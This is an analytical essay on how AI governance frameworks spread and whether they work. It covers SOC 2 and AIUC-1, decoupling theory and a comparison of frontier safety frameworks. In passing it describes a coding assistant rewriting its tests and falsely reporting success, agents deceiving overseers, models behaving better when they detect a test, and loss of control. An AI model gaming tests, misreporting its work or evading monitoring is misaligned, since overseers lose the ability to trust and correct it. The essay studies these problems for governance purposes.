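Each firm's decision to copy is reasonable, because a firm that relied only on its own staff's assessment would be wrong 30% of the time, and copying lowers that rate a little. But the firms as a group hold far more information than they use. If eleven of them had published their assessments and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. In the model, ninety-nine adoptions make it 75% likely that the framework is good, compared with 70% after a single favorable assessment, although a buyer who sees that many adopters may feel almost certain that it works.

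The result depends heavily on how well each firm can judge for itself:

| Each firm's assessment is right | Wrong if it decides alone | Cascades that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Security managers have long experience with stolen passwords, and their assessment of a second login step is probably right most of the time, so copying that control is safe. Few companies can judge whether a review process makes an AI system less likely to deceive people, so the top row is probably closer to the truth for that control. In this model, the case for copying is strong for familiar risks and weak for risks that are new with AI.

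A cascade can also be broken by a little more information, because it rests on so little. If the ninety-nine adopters were followed by one firm that everyone knew to be right 80% of the time, that firm would reject the framework when its own assessment was unfavorable, and later firms would go back to relying on their own assessments. A published test could have the same effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see what their predecessors knew as well as what they did. In that second model, a wrong start doesn't last, because contrary evidence accumulates until behavior changes. AIUC's proposal for shared incident records would move banks in this direction, whereas a list of certificate holders only shows them who adopted.

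Unlike the framework in the model, a real one that starts out bad can improve, because companies learn something after they adopt it and committees revise standards. But real firms also answer to customers, and the firms in the model do not. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish cascades from conformity that rests on penalties for deviating or on the benefit of doing what others do. Penalties and benefits of that kind make people much less likely to change course than a cascade does. A supplier that stopped believing in SOC 2 would still lose the bank's contract if it gave up the report. An error that bad news would quickly correct in a pure cascade may therefore survive for years in a framework that buyers demand. The mimetic pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described can produce the same pattern of adoption as a cascade.

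### Need and ability as reasons for adoption

There is some evidence that companies adopt security frameworks not only because others have. Hsu, Lee and Straub (2012), in *Institutional Influences on Information Systems Security Innovations*, surveyed 140 organizations in South Korea in two stages. They accepted that organizations feel pressure to conform and asked what strengthens or weakens their response. They expected economic considerations to affect how far that pressure led an organization to adopt information security management, and the organization's capabilities to affect how far the new practice became part of its ordinary work.

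All six economic and capability factors tested had a significant influence, in addition to the pressure to conform. Two organizations under the same pressure could therefore respond differently, depending on what security was worth to them and what they were able to do. This is evidence against the idea that frameworks spread by conformity alone. Defenders of copying can reasonably argue that it benefits organizations that have something to protect and the skill to use the controls.

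The study supports them only up to a point. It measured adoption and assimilation, and an organization can build a control thoroughly into its work without having fewer breaches. An economic motive can also be hard to separate from a wish for legitimacy, since legitimacy also brings customers. The finding on capability is perhaps more useful for AI. A company with no one who understands its model can buy the same policies as a company with a research team, but will probably benefit much less from them.

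### AI risks that are security risks

Much of what can go wrong with AI is the kind of problem security controls were made for. Theft of a model is the clearest case. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. The defenses are the usual ones: limiting who can reach the files, encrypting them, logging every access and watching for large transfers.

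Data leaks are just as familiar. An assistant that searches a hospital's records may show one patient's file to another patient. Access rules are meant to prevent this, but an assistant that can read everything makes existing mistakes in those rules far easier to exploit.

Excessive permissions matter more with agents, AI systems that take actions through other software. AIUC recommends that each agent have its own identity and no more access than its task requires, a rule security managers have long applied to people. Its example is an agent that tries to make an unauthorized refund. The company using the agent restricts it to approved payment tools, caps the amounts, records each request and can require a person to approve sensitive ones. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority, and the company writes down what happened and what it fixed.

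Suppliers are another inherited problem. Someone who tampers with a code library, a dataset or a downloaded model can reach every company that uses it. Even an honest supplier can cause trouble by releasing a new version of a model that behaves differently. AIUC therefore wants a change of model, tool or permission to trigger a new assessment of whatever it affects. Companies already do this when they change important software.

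A deeper reason to start from security is that its controls don't depend on anyone's good character. A bank requires two signatures on a large payment without first working out which of its clerks are dishonest. A two-signature rule also limits what an AI agent can do, whether the agent is truthful, mistaken or deceptive. AIUC applies this principle to record-keeping. It notes that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took, and advises companies to rely on records of the agent's inputs, tool requests, approvals and results, and to treat the model's own explanations as unverified.

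This partly solves the problem of the coding assistant that rewrote its tests. An access rule was useless there only because the company had let the assistant edit every file. If the company makes the test files read-only, the assistant can't cheat that way, and an independent run of the tests will expose a false report. But read-only files also block legitimate changes to tests, which assistants often have good reason to make, and the defense works only against tricks that someone anticipated. It doesn't address the subscriber who asks for help with a pathogen, because in that case the company has no permission to restrict.

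### The accountants' extension of SOC 2 to AI

The largest attempt to extend existing security controls to AI comes from the accounting profession. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 19 October 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC have formed a partnership to offer what they call the "first comprehensive, independent review of business risk" from AI systems and agents. According to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), the offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, describes it as a pilot, with the full launch expected in early 2027.

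The AICPA had set out its reasons a year earlier in a joint paper with its Canadian counterpart. The press release, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), cites public worry about privacy, bias and misuse and says accountants are well placed to restore confidence. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports the paper's argument that many models are black boxes, so their users face errors they can't foresee and want an independent review. In a later Journal of Accountancy article, Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, says the profession has the credibility and skills for the job.

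Accountants have real credibility as auditors because they have licenses to lose, rules on independence and established methods for gathering evidence. A new profession of AI auditors would need many years to build the same. The argument that accountants' skills carry over to AI is weaker, because someone who is good at finding out whether a manager approved a change has no special ability to judge how a model will behave when a user tries to trick it.

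The auditors who work with AIUC accept that the older frameworks leave a gap, and they propose to fill it by adding another framework. Danny Manimbo of Schellman, an audit firm, says that AIUC-1 supplies agent-specific technical testing, which complements the risk-management focus of ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba, another audit firm, tells companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that they have a head start, because the two frameworks overlap in governance and data security. Companies have begun to combine the two. KPMG (2026), which already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, obtained AIUC-1 certification for an agent that interviews its staff to collect their expertise. The certification followed more than 900 technical tests, some of them on problems such as hallucination that no access rule covers. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certification is evidence of rigor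 but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks."

All of these organizations have something to sell. The AICPA's members charge for SOC 2 examinations, and the joint paper presents AI assurance as a new opportunity for them. Schellman and Sensiba are paid by the companies they audit. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Schellman certified the agents of Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, so even the early customers include a supplier to audit firms. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC launched publicly with $15 million from investors and a plan to insure companies against damage by AI agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to look at how the standard is governed before they decide how much a certificate is worth.

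These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but their enthusiasm adds little to the evidence. An auditor gets its fee whether or not the certified agent later causes harm, but an insurer that pays the claims loses money when a control fails, so it has good reason to find out which controls reduce losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss the insurer bears and what the policy covers. A mistaken refund leads to a claim of a known size, but when a model helps a stranger do harm, the policyholder has no claim to make unless someone can trace the harm and hold the policyholder liable.

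### Extending the base to what is new

Defenders of borrowed controls can concede that a security framework doesn't yet cover AI, but they need to show that its owners will extend it to what is new and that the extension will change what auditors examine. The AICPA has at least begun to extend SOC 2. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA proposed a revision of the criteria with new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning (the corruption of training data) and manipulation of a model through its prompts, among other subjects. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt it sooner.

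A minimum that can be raised should work like this, and the proposal would reach every company that renews its SOC 2 report. But it won't bind anyone until more than a year after it was proposed, and a model that a company uses today may no longer be in use by then. Points of focus are also weaker than criteria. In SOC 2 they describe what a company might consider in meeting a criterion, and the company doesn't have to address each one.

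Much also depends on how auditors interpret the new wording. For model monitoring, a company could keep dated records showing that an employee looked at a dashboard every week, and an auditor could sample the records and find them complete. The auditor could instead plant some false reports of finished work among an agent's outputs and see whether the monitoring catches them. An audit report would list either one as a control that operated, but only the second test would give a customer reason to think the company would notice if its agent deceived it.

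## The view that a framework can be followed in full and still miss the risk

A company can follow its policy by checking a monitoring dashboard every week and still leave customers no safer, if the dashboard can't show that an AI agent has lied about finishing a task. This problem is called means-ends decoupling. Diligent organizations are as vulnerable to it as careless ones, and enforcing the policy better won't solve it.

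### How pressure for accountability can open a second gap

Walter Powell had earlier explained with Paul DiMaggio why organizations grow alike. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Powell (2012) reviewed the research on decoupling and argued that its focus on the gap between policy and practice had hidden a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends.

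The schools that Meyer and Rowan described could adopt policies without carrying them out because outsiders rarely checked. Bromley and Powell think this has become harder because funders, regulators and the public now expect organizations to account for themselves on everything from the natural environment to employee morale. This pressure leads organizations to carry out more of their policies. But they also have to show that they did, and activities are usually easier to document than their effects. If nobody can tell how an activity affects the goal, an organization can get good at the activity without getting closer to the goal.

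Bromley and Powell expect this to make organizations more complicated internally, cause constant reform, and divert resources from their main goals. An AI company might set up an office to collect evidence of oversight, reorganize it after each incident because nobody knows which part failed, and staff it with engineers who would otherwise be testing models.

*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) examines how this happens in charities. It draws on interviews with the leaders of 200 nonprofits around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Funders often made a plan a condition of funding. Some organizations never put the plan into practice, while others made planning a routine that had little to do with their main purpose. Bromley and colleagues compare this routine with the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of audits, in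 which organizations create audit committees and internal auditors to deal with outside auditors, and the audits do take place, but at some distance from the main work.

"Ends" here can mean the goals of the organization's main business or the purpose of a particular practice. Bromley and colleagues also give the example of recycling, which may well reduce a company's waste even if it does nothing for the company's main business. For a compliance framework, the more serious failure is a control that doesn't achieve even its own purpose.

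*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that more oversight of AI can leave a company with less control over it. Legal, ethics, cybersecurity, audit and procurement departments each acquire some authority, until nobody has enough to act. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis. One test would be to compare how quickly companies with many layers of oversight and companies with few can shut down a misbehaving AI agent.

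### The two gaps in numbers

In this invented example, 90% of the firms in an industry adopt a framework, and 70% of those implement it. The controls cover 20% of the ways harm arises and halve the harm from those. If all firms and all the ways harm arises contribute equally, total harm falls by 6.3%. The table compares this with the reductions that better implementation and wider coverage would bring.

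| Situation | Calculation | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 6.3% |
| Every adopter implements the framework | 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 9% |
| Controls touch 60% of the ways harm arises | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 18.9% |
| Both improvements | 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 27% |

If every adopter fully implemented the framework, the reduction in harm would grow by less than three percentage points. Even if every firm adopted and implemented it, harm would fall by only 10%. Extending the framework to cover more of the risk would triple the benefit, even with three in ten adopters still ignoring the rules.

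Implementation is much easier to check. An auditor can estimate the 70% by sampling records. To estimate the 20%, someone has to work out all the ways harm can arise, including those the framework's writers never thought of.

A wider framework might also be vaguer, so fewer firms might implement it. With these figures, it would still reduce harm more than the starting point if more than 23% of adopters implemented it, and more than full implementation of the narrow framework if more than a third did. When coverage is already good, raising implementation helps more. If the controls touched 80% of the ways harm arises, full implementation would reduce harm by 36%, while full coverage at the old implementation rate would reduce it by 31.5%. The case for working on coverage therefore depends on how much the existing controls miss. The example also assumes that people whom the controls stop don't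 find another way to do the same harm, which is doubtful for deliberate misuse.

### Opaque fields

In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014), Frank Wijen, a management scholar in Rotterdam, tries to explain when organizations that comply with a standard also achieve its goal. He thinks this depends on how opaque the field is. In an opaque field, observers struggle to see what organizations do, work out what causes what, and measure the results. The main example is voluntary sustainability standards, where a shopper can't tell from a chocolate bar whether a child picked the cocoa.

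Wijen traces opacity to three conditions. The first is causal complexity, where many factors affect one another and outcomes feed back into their causes. Second, practices vary across the field, so it is hard for a firm to know whose example to follow. Third, outsiders can't watch what firms do, so a firm can pretend to comply. Firms in an opaque field may therefore fail to comply because they overlook the relevant issues, don't know how to deal with them, or have no reason to try.

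The owners of a standard can respond with concrete rules that apply to everyone, rewards and penalties, and training in best practices. Farmers then know what to do, inspectors know what to look for, and a farm that cheats may lose its label. Wijen argues that without such measures, standards in opaque fields are unlikely to get real compliance.

The same measures can make the goal harder to reach. A concrete rule deals with one cause but may make another worse. A uniform rule suits some places badly, and strict enforcement stops people who understand the local problem from trying something better. Wijen therefore adds a trade-off to Bromley and Powell's account. In an opaque field, closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between means and ends.

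Wijen discusses Fairtrade's ban on child labor, which is clear and fairly easy to inspect. Fairtrade's broader mission is to help producers escape poverty, but the Forum of African Investigative Reporters found in 2012 that many small farmers saw a risk that enforcing the ban would leave families with less income and unable to send their children to school. A farm could then obey the rule and end up with children who neither work nor study. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide schooling. That would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a child is in the field but not how many hours the child worked last week.

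The evidence for this case is weak because the farmers described a risk, not a measured fall in school attendance, and they had their own reasons to dislike the ban. The case shows how a rule could miss its goal, but it doesn't show that stricter enforcement generally makes this worse. Wijen presents the trade-off as a theory and calls for research to test it.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a framework requires a person to approve every change that a coding assistant makes. The assistant makes 300 changes a day, so the approver spends a few seconds on each and relies on the assistant's own summary. Every change has a signature, and an auditor finds nothing wrong. A team might instead lock the test files, rerun the tests independently and examine ten changes closely. This would probably catch more of the assistant's false reports, but the team would fail the audit because 290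 changes had no signature.

### Wijen's remedies and what they cost

Wijen proposes that the owners of a standard think through the side effects of a rule before imposing it. They can map how the people and factors involved affect one another, then use simulations or scenarios to compare possible rules. This might have revealed the problem with the child-labor ban. But a simulation is reliable only if its account of the causes is accurate, and in an opaque field people understand the causes poorly.

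They can also try to get adopters to share the standard's goal by screening applicants, training them regularly and encouraging them to learn from one another. Firms that care about the goal need fewer rules and can be trusted with more freedom. Wijen admits that it would be naive to expect purely self-interested firms to come to share the goal. Screening may also exclude the firms whose conduct most needs to improve.

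The remaining proposal is to keep a few core rules for everyone and add niche standards for different circumstances. GlobalGAP, a farming standard, already has versions for different settings. Starbucks and the charity Conservation International ran field experiments for a coffee standard in developing countries to find out what worked there. But someone has to decide which circumstances deserve their own rules, and firms will have an interest in arguing for the mildest version. Buyers also lose some of the convenience of a single certificate that means the same thing everywhere.

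Wijen thinks these remedies can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. More flexibility always makes it easier to adopt a standard in name only.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit this theory neatly, because it gives companies latitude in how they treat risks but has strict requirements for evidence. A company could use that latitude to adapt the standard sensibly to its own product, or it could judge its risks too leniently and still have to produce a great deal of paperwork.

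### The dispute over whether this is decoupling at all

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using one name for both gaps. In their view, policy-practice decoupling is about legitimacy. The decoupling lasts while outsiders have confidence in the organization and ends when they start checking and punishing. They consider a means that doesn't achieve its end a technical problem that requires better design or a better calculation of costs and benefits.

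Haack and Schoeneborn also doubt that goals stay fixed long enough for anything to separate from them. They belong to a tradition that studies how people create shared meanings, and in that view people often discover their goals by seeing what they have the means to do. Companies, campaigners and governments also keep renegotiating goals such as sustainability.

They also object that Wijen's trade-off is static. A company may adopt a policy for show and publicly promise to live up to it. Critics then hold the company to its promise, and its managers can't easily back out. Over time, practice catches up with the policy and both sides revise their goals. On this account, adopting a policy for show may be a step toward governance that works.

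Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, replied that the critics had not contested the central argument about opacity. Meyer and Rowan had written of myths that present formal structures as rational means to desirable ends, so the concern with ends was there from the start. Wijen called it "outrageous" to suggest that scholars of institutions should study failure and leave solutions to others. Wijen conceded that, over time, adoption for show can become real and views of the goal may partly converge. But a company that wants profit and a standard-setter that wants less pollution have different interests, and even extensive discussion may not remove the difference.

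The argument about names matters little for judging whether a control works. The point about shifting goals matters more, because a company can appear to meet its goal by redefining it. If the stated aim of AI governance becomes "documented human oversight," the 300 signatures achieve it. This is easier with a broad goal like "responsible AI" than with a specific one like preventing deception, since an engineer who believes a false report has been deceived however the company defines its goal.

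The hope that companies will grow into their promises also depends on critics who can see when a company falls short. Critics can see that a promised policy doesn't exist, but they will find it much harder to see that an existing policy has no effect. Public pressure may therefore close the gap between policy and practice without ensuring that the practice reduces the risk.

### What some companies did differently

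Nestlé set up a system to monitor and remedy child labor in its supply chain and provided local training. Years later, it had still not substantially reduced child labor on cocoa farms, according to *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared four multinationals, under invented names, to learn why some companies' social and environmental programs achieve their goals and others' don't. They used 81 interviews with managers and 70 reports, news articles and web pages.

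The researchers could judge the results of 13 programs. They counted a program as successful only if both the managers and the people it was meant to help thought it had worked. Three programs did not meet this standard because only the managers thought they had worked. Success was more common at a mining company they call SouthMining and a water company, WaterCo, than at another mining company, NorthMining, and a tobacco company, TobaCo.

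At SouthMining and WaterCo, local managers experimented with their programs. They found out what was happening around their sites, adapted the programs to it, and used what they learned from each change to make the next. NorthMining and TobaCo gathered information centrally and used it to make their programs consistent. An adviser at NorthMining explained that its businesses had to be accredited to the ISO 14000 environmental standards, which also brought in outside auditors. Accreditation didn't prevent the poor results, though this doesn't show that it caused them.

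One of SouthMining's successes was an HIV program that it developed in consultation with the community. Within three years, about 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered, and nearly half of those had started treatment. (The researchers altered published figures by up to 10% to keep the companies anonymous.) SouthMining's whistle-blowing program for mine safety failed. Managers thought it worked, but the intended beneficiaries did not, and the people running it had not gathered the local knowledge that informed the successful programs.

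All four companies ranked regulation as the strongest outside pressure on them, ahead of pressure from society and from other companies. Similar pressure led to different results, which suggests that a company has some room to avoid Wijen's trade-off through how it organizes the work. But the sample is only four companies in three industries. The researchers also relied partly on managers to describe both how a program worked and whether it succeeded, and managers whose program was going well may have had more reason to talk about local learning.

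The finding creates a difficulty for certification because, as Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out, outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate than consistency. If forty hospitals each test an AI assistant on their own cases and adjust its controls, an auditor has to understand forty different sets of controls. One procedure for all forty would be far cheaper to audit, even if it worked less well.

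### How opaque frontier AI is

The most capable AI models fit Wijen's description. Developers keep much of their training and testing confidential, so outsiders see little of what they do. Whether a model causes harm can depend on its instructions, the tools it can use and the person using it, and each new version may change how these interact. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model, though different things can go wrong in each.

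The effect of controls against catastrophic misuse is especially hard to measure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 2% a year and a control cuts it to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82% without the control and 90% with it. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the control worked.

In one respect, though, a model is less opaque than a cocoa farm, because people can test it directly. A developer can give a coding assistant a thousand tasks that it cannot honestly complete and count how often it claims success. If it makes 100 false claims without a control and 50 with it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can then remove the control and repeat the test, whereas Fairtrade can't observe the same village under the same conditions both with and without a ban on child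 labor.

Testers can examine safeguards against misuse in a similar way, by trying to get past them. This measures how well the safeguards work, but not how many people would have caused harm without them or whether those people could have found the same help elsewhere. Tests of deception are also limited, because users do things testers didn't think of, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

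Opacity also depends on the observer. A developer may know quite precisely how often its model gives false reports, while a customer has only the certificate and whatever the developer publishes. A farm's practices are hard to observe partly because of its remoteness, whereas a model's behavior is hard for outsiders to observe largely because the developer controls access to the tests and their results. The developer could change this by giving independent testers access.

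Where a result can be measured, a framework can combine strict rules with freedom. It could cap the rate of false reports on tasks the company hasn't seen, and let the company decide how to stay under the cap. Wijen makes a similar exception for sport, which is fairly transparent, so strict anti-doping tests needn't undermine fair play. But Wijen also asks whether students with high grades are brighter or just better at exams, and a developer could likewise train a model just to do well on the test. The final harm from catastrophic misuse can't be measured in a comparable way, so frameworks will have to rely more on rules about safeguards and conduct, and Wijen's trade-off is more likely to apply.

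## Are AI governance documents alike because they were copied?

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published frontier safety frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model, some form of oversight, and plans for updates. These similarities may come from copying, but they could also have arisen without it, because the companies build similar products with similar dangers and many answer to the same governments.

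### How to recognize copying

A shared feature is good evidence of copying only if it would be unlikely to appear without it. Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons, for example, but anyone who asks how a capable chatbot could help kill many people will soon think of biological weapons.

Adoption dates can rule out copying when the supposed source didn't exist yet, but they can't prove it, because the later company may already have been working on the same problem. Dates are more useful when compared with outside events. If several companies publish just before a legal deadline, the deadline probably explains the timing better than imitation does.

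Reused text is stronger evidence of copying than similar commitments are. Two companies may independently decide to test their models every six months, but they are unlikely to write the same forty-word sentence about it. But identical sentences don't show that either company copied the other, since both may have used a consultant's template or the wording of a law.

Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying. If two companies' policies both refer to an "Appendix D" that neither policy has, neither the risk nor a regulator's demand would explain the error, so the two texts almost certainly have a common source.

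A control that doesn't fit the company also suggests copying. If a developer offers its model only through its own website but has detailed rules for customers who download it, the rules probably came from elsewhere, though the developer might be planning to offer downloads later. When differences between documents match differences between products, that suggests someone thought about what each document should say.

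AI developers may write frameworks because they face the same danger or the same pressure from governments and customers. To tell which, researchers need companies that face only one of the two. If the danger is the reason, developers with similarly capable models should write frameworks whether or not a government or customer asks.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, after developing it with METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Later that month METR proposed that other developers adopt similar policies (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The core of such a policy is a promise to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, if a model can give a science graduate substantial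 help with a biological weapon, the developer must secure the model against theft and stop users from getting that help. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, later called such promises "if-then commitments" and argued that people could agree on them without agreeing on how soon the danger would arrive.

Anthropic had no earlier framework of this kind to copy. The normative mechanism is the closest of DiMaggio and Powell's three, because specialists developed an idea of good practice and offered it to the whole field. METR still offers help to developers who want to write such a policy.

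OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Imitation under uncertainty is a plausible explanation, because Anthropic, a respected competitor, had just published a new kind of document, no law required one, and nobody knew whether it would work. But both companies were building some of the most capable models in the world and had the same reasons to worry as Anthropic, so they could have adopted frameworks in the same order without imitating it.

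At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. This was a mild form of coercive pressure, because governments had obtained a public promise but could not fine anyone for breaking it. Of the seventeen signatories without a framework at the time of the summit, nine had published one by December 2025. Six of the other eight had published nothing similar, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The remaining two were IBM, which had summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

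None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, although seventeen Chinese companies made separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek, which signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. A developer can therefore investigate these dangers without adopting the kind of document its Western competitors have adopted. This suggests that whether a developer adopts a framework depends on its audience as well as the danger, though Chinese developers may also judge the danger differently.

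Legal pressure came next. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a safety framework and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic responded with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and said that publishing such a document is one of the law's key requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Coercive pressure is the natural explanation for that timing.

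Legislators had themselves borrowed from the companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The clearest reuse of text in this history is New York's law, signed in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is nearly identical to California's.

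Companies can now also start from a template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which contains sample wording and blanks to fill in and which anyone may reuse. It draws on the European code and on METR's comparison of existing policies. A company that writes a framework today could be imitating Anthropic, complying with California law or using METR's template, and the resulting documents might look much the same. Researchers could search newer frameworks for METR's sample sentences, but frameworks written before the laws and the template appeared would provide better evidence of imitation between companies.

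METR's December 2025 total of twelve is still the latest careful count, and Zhang and colleagues used it in a paper presented in June 2026. The total is probably too low now that California requires large developers to publish frameworks. Companies have also revised their existing frameworks many times. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's, which followed four earlier versions between February and May 2026.

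### What the twelve frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for releasing a model | 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability levels that trigger new protections | 9 |
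| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The frameworks contain 89 of the 108 possible entries, or 82%. Six have all nine elements, while the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has only four. This is weaker evidence of a common model than it looks, because METR drew up its original list in 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table therefore partly measures how closely the later frameworks resemble those three. An element that only the later companies thought of could easily be missing from the list.

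The most common elements are also among the easiest to include. METR counts a stated intention to set up oversight as meeting the oversight element, and almost any corporate policy has a procedure for updates. Only eight frameworks include conditions for halting development, which could force a company to give up a product.

Differences in the details make wholesale copying less likely. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, but they set the limits in different places. Anthropic's 2025 framework concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, refers to a person with only introductory biology experience. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. Microsoft has separate levels for help to experts and to people with less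 training. The same model could therefore cross one company's limit but not another's.

Differences in these limits suggest that the companies did not simply copy from one another, since the limits would have been the easiest part to copy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes them as ad hoc, with little justification, and fragmented overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

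Some of the differences may reflect the companies' own products and views. Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular areas of use more than the others do, and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Magic and xAI rely more on numerical test scores. A company that only wanted to look like its competitors would have had little reason to make these choices, though the choices may still be mistaken.

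### SaferAI's assessment

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues measured how much the twelve frameworks commit their companies to. They did the work at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI developers' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score on each criterion runs from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than wording such as "we may consider."

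The researchers gave four groups of criteria equal weight and weighted the criteria within each group by importance. The identification group covers finding risks, and the analysis group covers deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The treatment group covers protections, and the governance group covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
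|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
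| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that adopted the highest-scoring commitment on each of the 65 criteria. It would score 54%, three times the median. The strong commitments are spread across many companies. A company that copied Anthropic on treatment and governance and OpenAI on identification and analysis would still score only 37.5%. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the study's five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

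The frameworks are weakest on risks that nobody has listed yet. Nine companies score 0% for having a process to identify such risks, and the other three score at most 10%. One such process would be to ask experts to look for dangerous uses of a new model without giving them a list of categories. Amazon and G42 indicate that their testing might reveal new risks, but neither makes this an explicit aim. A gap common to all twelve frameworks is much weaker evidence of copying than a shared reference to a nonexistent Appendix D. The reference needs a common source, whereas companies can easily leave out something difficult without copying anyone.

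Every company scores below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" without saying how to tell whether a risk qualifies. Two give numbers for the harm. xAI refers to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI to death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither says how likely that harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable. A developer that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of such harm could therefore use the same definition as one that accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance.

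Loss of control is the danger that an AI system acts on its own in ways people can't stop, perhaps after deceiving them. The median score for protections against it is 6%, and OpenAI's is the highest at 30%. OpenAI describes how it would want a model to behave but not how it would ensure this. Anthropic commits to an affirmative case that its models are safe but gives no plan for producing one. Google DeepMind says it is researching approaches. These vague commitments may be honest, since nobody yet has a reliable method, but they leave outsiders unable to judge whether a company is prepared.

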